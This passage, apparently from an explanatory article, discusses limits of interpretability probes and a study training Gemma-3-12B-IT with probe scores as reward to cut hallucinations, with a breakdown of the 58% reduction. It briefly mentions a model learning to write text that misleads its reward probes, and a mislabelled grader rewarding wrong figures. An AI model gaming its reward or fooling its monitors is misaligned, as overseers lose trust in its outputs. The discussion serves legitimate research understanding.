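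A more basic problem is that activations are only numbers, so someone has to decide which training examples to label as correct uses of "income". If the labeller wrongly thinks that the rule means take-home pay, the probe will learn to detect take-home pay and the tester will call it "income". An intervention might then correctly show that the model uses take-home pay to reach its verdicts, but the tester would conclude that the model uses income as intended.

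### Features as a training reward

Researchers have begun to train models with probe scores as the reward. Prasad and colleagues, who work at the interpretability company Goodfire, did this to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. They trained Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open-weight Google model, in four stages:

1. One probe finds factual claims in the model's answer, and a second predicts whether each claim is false.
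2. When the second probe flags a claim, the model has to choose whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and write a suitable response.
3. Further probes score the retraction or correction. The reward multiplies this score by ratings for legibility and relevance.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the model using these rewards.

During training, the reward probes read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model as it processes the new response, so the model in training can't raise its reward just by changing its own activations. It might still learn to write text that misleads the probes.

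The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of that reduction came from the trained model making fewer false claims initially. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was still writing, which improved what followed, and 13 came from the retractions and corrections themselves. The 58% reduction also required writing 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim and using the probes to choose the best. With the same monitoring and inserted corrections, the untrained model reduced hallucinations by roughly 31%, so much of the benefit came from the monitoring, not the training.

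For this purpose, the probes only need to show that information is present. A reward probe works if its scores agree with the labels, even if the original model doesn't use the same information when it writes. Prasad and colleagues describe the scores as reflecting the model's beliefs and found them well calibrated. Good calibration here means that the scores agree with whoever or whatever supplied the labels, as it does for a process reward model.

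Here the labels came from another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which searched the web to decide whether a claim was supported. The probes imitate its judgements at about a ninetieth of the cost per scored correction. This is reasonable for factual claims, which a search can often settle and people can check against the sources. A search is less likely to settle what "income" means in one office's benefit rule. If the grader used the everyday sense, training would reward the model for changing 34,000 to 27,500.
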